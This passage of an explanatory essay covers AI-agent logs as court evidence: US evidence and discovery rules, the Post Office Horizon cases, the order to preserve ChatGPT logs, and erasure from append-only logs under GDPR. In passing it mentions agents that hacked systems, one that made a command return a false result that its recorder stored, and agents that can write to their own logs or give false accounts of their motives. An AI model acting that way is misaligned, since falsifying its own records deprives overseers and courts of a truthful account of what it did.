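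The suit also alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, California had far less to work with than the outside investigators OpenAI invited in. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about. The company says it has engaged constructively with the state, and no court has ruled on the point.

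The complaint alleges that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, its own responders found the stolen credentials on 20 July and then told Hugging Face. Messages with reliable timestamps from both companies should show which version is correct.

### How a log becomes evidence in a US court

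Suppose a customer sues the operator of an agent that deleted a database, and offers the agent's log as evidence. In federal court, the operator can object that the log is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records. The record must be made at or near the time of the event, using information from someone with knowledge of it, and the business must make such records regularly. The judge can still exclude the log if the operator shows that its source or preparation was untrustworthy.

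Many entries in an agent's log do not need this exception, because the rules define hearsay as a statement by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker and coordinates generated automatically by Google Earth were not hearsay. By the same reasoning, a server's reply to a deletion request is probably not hearsay, but an engineer's note in the same log is. The agent's written reasoning is harder to classify because it reads like testimony, but no person made it. The hearsay rule may therefore not exclude a false account of the agent's motives.

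Reports that a company writes after an accident are weaker evidence than its routine logs. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about a crash as a business record, because the railway had taken it mainly for use in litigation. A company's postmortem could face the same objection, which is another reason to preserve the original log entries.

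Rule 803(7) also lets a party use the absence of an entry as evidence that an event did not happen, if the business regularly recorded events of that kind. If the log contains no approval for the deletion, the customer could argue that nobody approved it. The operator could answer that its recorder loses entries under load, as Jing's did. Both sides therefore have a reason to test whether the log is complete.

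The customer must also authenticate the log by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the customer says it is. Three provisions are useful for this:

- Rule 901(b)(9) lets a witness describe the process that produced the record and show that it gives accurate results. For an agent's log, this could be an engineer who explains where the recorder sits and how the company tested it.
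- Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process produced the record accurately, so that the engineer may not need to appear in court.
- Rule 902(14) does the same for copied data. The person usually certifies that the hash of the copy matches the hash of the original.

Matching hashes prove that a copy is the same as the original, but not that the original was true. In July, an agent made a command return the wrong word, and the recorder stored that word. A technician could copy the transcript, find that the hashes match and honestly sign a certificate, and the court would still receive a false result. The committee that drafted these rules noted similarly that a certificate establishes only authenticity and that the opponent can still challenge the content.

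Proposed Rule 707 would require judges to apply the reliability test for experts to machine output that amounts to an expert opinion, if a party offers it without an expert witness. The test covers the data, the methods and how well they fit the case. The rule would probably not affect a plain list of commands, but it could affect a classification that required judgement, such as the one AI analysts made of 100 agents' motives in July. The public comment period ended in February 2026, and under the federal rulemaking calendar the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

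### When the log is gone

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic data for a current lawsuit or one it should have anticipated, and the lost data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as allowing evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to assume the data were unfavourable or deciding the case against that party.

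Whether deleting a record breaches the duty to preserve it depends mostly on timing. Suppose an operator deletes transcripts after 30 days. An agent destroys a customer's data on day 1, and the customer's lawyer writes to the operator on day 20. If the operator still lets the transcript expire on day 30, it has breached that duty, though perhaps only through carelessness. If nobody notices the damage until day 40, the operator may have had no reason to expect a lawsuit when the transcript expired, and will usually face no sanction. Rule 37(e) therefore gives operators little reason to choose a longer retention period in advance, so that reason has to come from a law such as the AI Act or from a contract.

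The letter from the 15 attorneys general makes it very hard for OpenAI to claim that, after 3 August, it did not expect litigation. It is harder to show that OpenAI expected litigation when it wiped the machines after the alert on 19 July, because it had not yet connected its agents to Hugging Face. California's suit is in a state court, which has its own rules on lost evidence.

Operators should also be able to prove when they stopped routine deletion. The simplest way is to record the suspension in the append-only log, with the time, the systems it covers and the name of the person who ordered it.

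### The Post Office cases

British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, mostly for theft or false accounting. The cases relied on data from Horizon, an accounting system Fujitsu had built for the Post Office. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself between 1999 and 2015. Horizon showed money missing from branches, and the Post Office treated the shortfalls as real.

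Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Defendants prosecuted over shortfalls shown by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, rarely could, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, tried to get more of those records before her trial in 2010, largely without success, and was sent to prison while pregnant.

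In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the branch's knowledge. Much of the evidence came from a different set of records, the error logs and fault reports that Fujitsu's engineers had written. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament cancelled hundreds more by law.

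Hashes would not have prevented these convictions. Fujitsu's archive already had digital seals to reveal later changes. A valid seal on a £1,000 shortfall would have shown that Horizon had stored that figure, not that the money was missing. An investigator needed to know how the figure arose and who could have changed it before the system sealed it.

The presumption made some sense for simple evidence such as breath-test readings and text messages, because making prosecutors prove that each one was reliable would slow ordinary trials and rarely help anyone. Software as complicated as Horizon is different because it can fail in one branch and work in the next. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on how to replace the presumption and suggested leaving routine kinds of digital evidence out of any new test. The consultation did not itself change the law.

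Logs of AI agents should be classed with complicated software. A company that uses such a log against a customer or an employee should have to disclose the recorder's known faults, the results of any completeness tests, and a list of everyone who could write to the log, including the agent. A defendant can't challenge the record without that information.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Keeping more evidence can harm the people whose conversations it contains. In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for training models on its articles without permission. The *Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence and argued that people who had used it to get around a paywall might delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

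The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It applied to most consumer accounts but not to business customers with agreements under which OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to people who had no part in the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep most new chats as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

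The parties then fought over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only chats that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, partly because chats that did not copy any articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

The judges were right about the sample, because search results cannot show how common something is. The first order is harder to defend, because the sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and so included none of the chats that users created after May 2025 and OpenAI kept against their wishes. Keeping a random sample of newly deleted chats, with names removed at storage, would have preserved much of the evidence while affecting far fewer people.

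### The right to erasure

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances. *Forgotten @ Scale* (2019) explains that the right does not apply where another law prevents deletion, and that a company must pass an erasure request on to anyone it has disclosed the data to. For an AI agent, those recipients could include the companies that provide its model and tools.

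The exception for other laws covers only the laws of the EU and its member states, so a US court order does not qualify by itself. A separate exception covers data that a company needs for legal claims. An operator can use it to keep the transcripts of a particular accident, but would struggle to justify keeping every transcript forever in case someone sues.

The AI Act's logging duties will help operators justify keeping logs, because they create a legal obligation to keep some logs for at least six months. These duties have been postponed to December 2027, so for now most operators have to justify their logs on other grounds, such as a legitimate interest in security. Even after that date, data protection law can override the six-month minimum.

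An operator can break data protection rules in how it logs erasures. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded a company in 2022 for storing too much information about erasure requests. The paper advises companies to keep deleted data out of their logs, record only what is essential, and set an expiry date. An operator could log "erased 14 entries at the request of a data subject" with a time and a case number, and keep the person's name in a separate file that it can delete later.

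### Deleting from a log that cannot change

An append-only log seems incompatible with erasure, because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. The usual solution has four parts:

1. The recorder encrypts the content of each entry and stores it in an ordinary database.
2. It puts only a hash of the content in the permanent log, with a few details such as the time and the name of the tool.
3. It keeps the encryption keys in a third place.
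4. To erase an entry, the operator destroys its key and, if possible, the encrypted content too. The permanent log stays intact, and all its proofs still work.

Destroying the key also makes forgotten backups of the content unreadable. But the operator has to destroy every copy of the key and anything that could recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an entry's key is not enough in the Agent Flight Recorder, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the entry's key.

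Suppose a batch holds 100 entries and a customer asks the operator to erase three. The operator has to calculate the keys for the other 97, protect them with a new key, and destroy the batch key. This may still fail because an operator with a backup of the master secret can recreate the batch key and read the three entries. A better design for personal data would give each person or session an independent random key that the operator can delete without affecting anything else.

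The legal effect of destroying the keys is uncertain. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) objects that encryption only makes data pseudonymous, meaning that someone with the right information can still connect them to a person, so data protection duties continue. This is clearly right while a key exists, but the argument that the content is anonymous becomes much stronger once every copy is gone. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that whether pseudonymous data count as personal can depend on whether the holder can identify the person. But the times and tool names in the permanent log may still identify someone. If only one customer received a refund at 14:03, for example, that entry is about them even if no one can read the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that key destruction satisfies the GDPR.

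Encryption also makes a log harder to search. According to the 2021 paper, if all the content is encrypted, past entries are nearly impossible to find for anyone but the people they concern, who would have to try their keys on every block. The paper proposes labelling entries with one-time pseudonyms instead, so that people can search the log and the operator can later make the entries anonymous. An AI operator could similarly label entries with random session numbers and later delete the list that connects them to customers.

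Erasure weakens the log as evidence. Once the key is destroyed, the permanent log shows that an entry existed at a certain time but not what it contained. If the customer kept a copy of the conversation, the old hash can still confirm that the copy is genuine, but only with the secret random value that the operator added before hashing. An operator that keeps this value can also use it to test guesses about the deleted text, so operators should normally destroy it with the key, after offering customers a copy of both the entry and the value.

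A court could treat destroying a key as destroying evidence. Before each deletion, the operator's software should therefore check whether the entry is under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve material for a case) and require a second person to approve any exception. When a hold covers a conversation that the user wants erased, the operator can restrict access to it until the case ends, then immediately delete the key.
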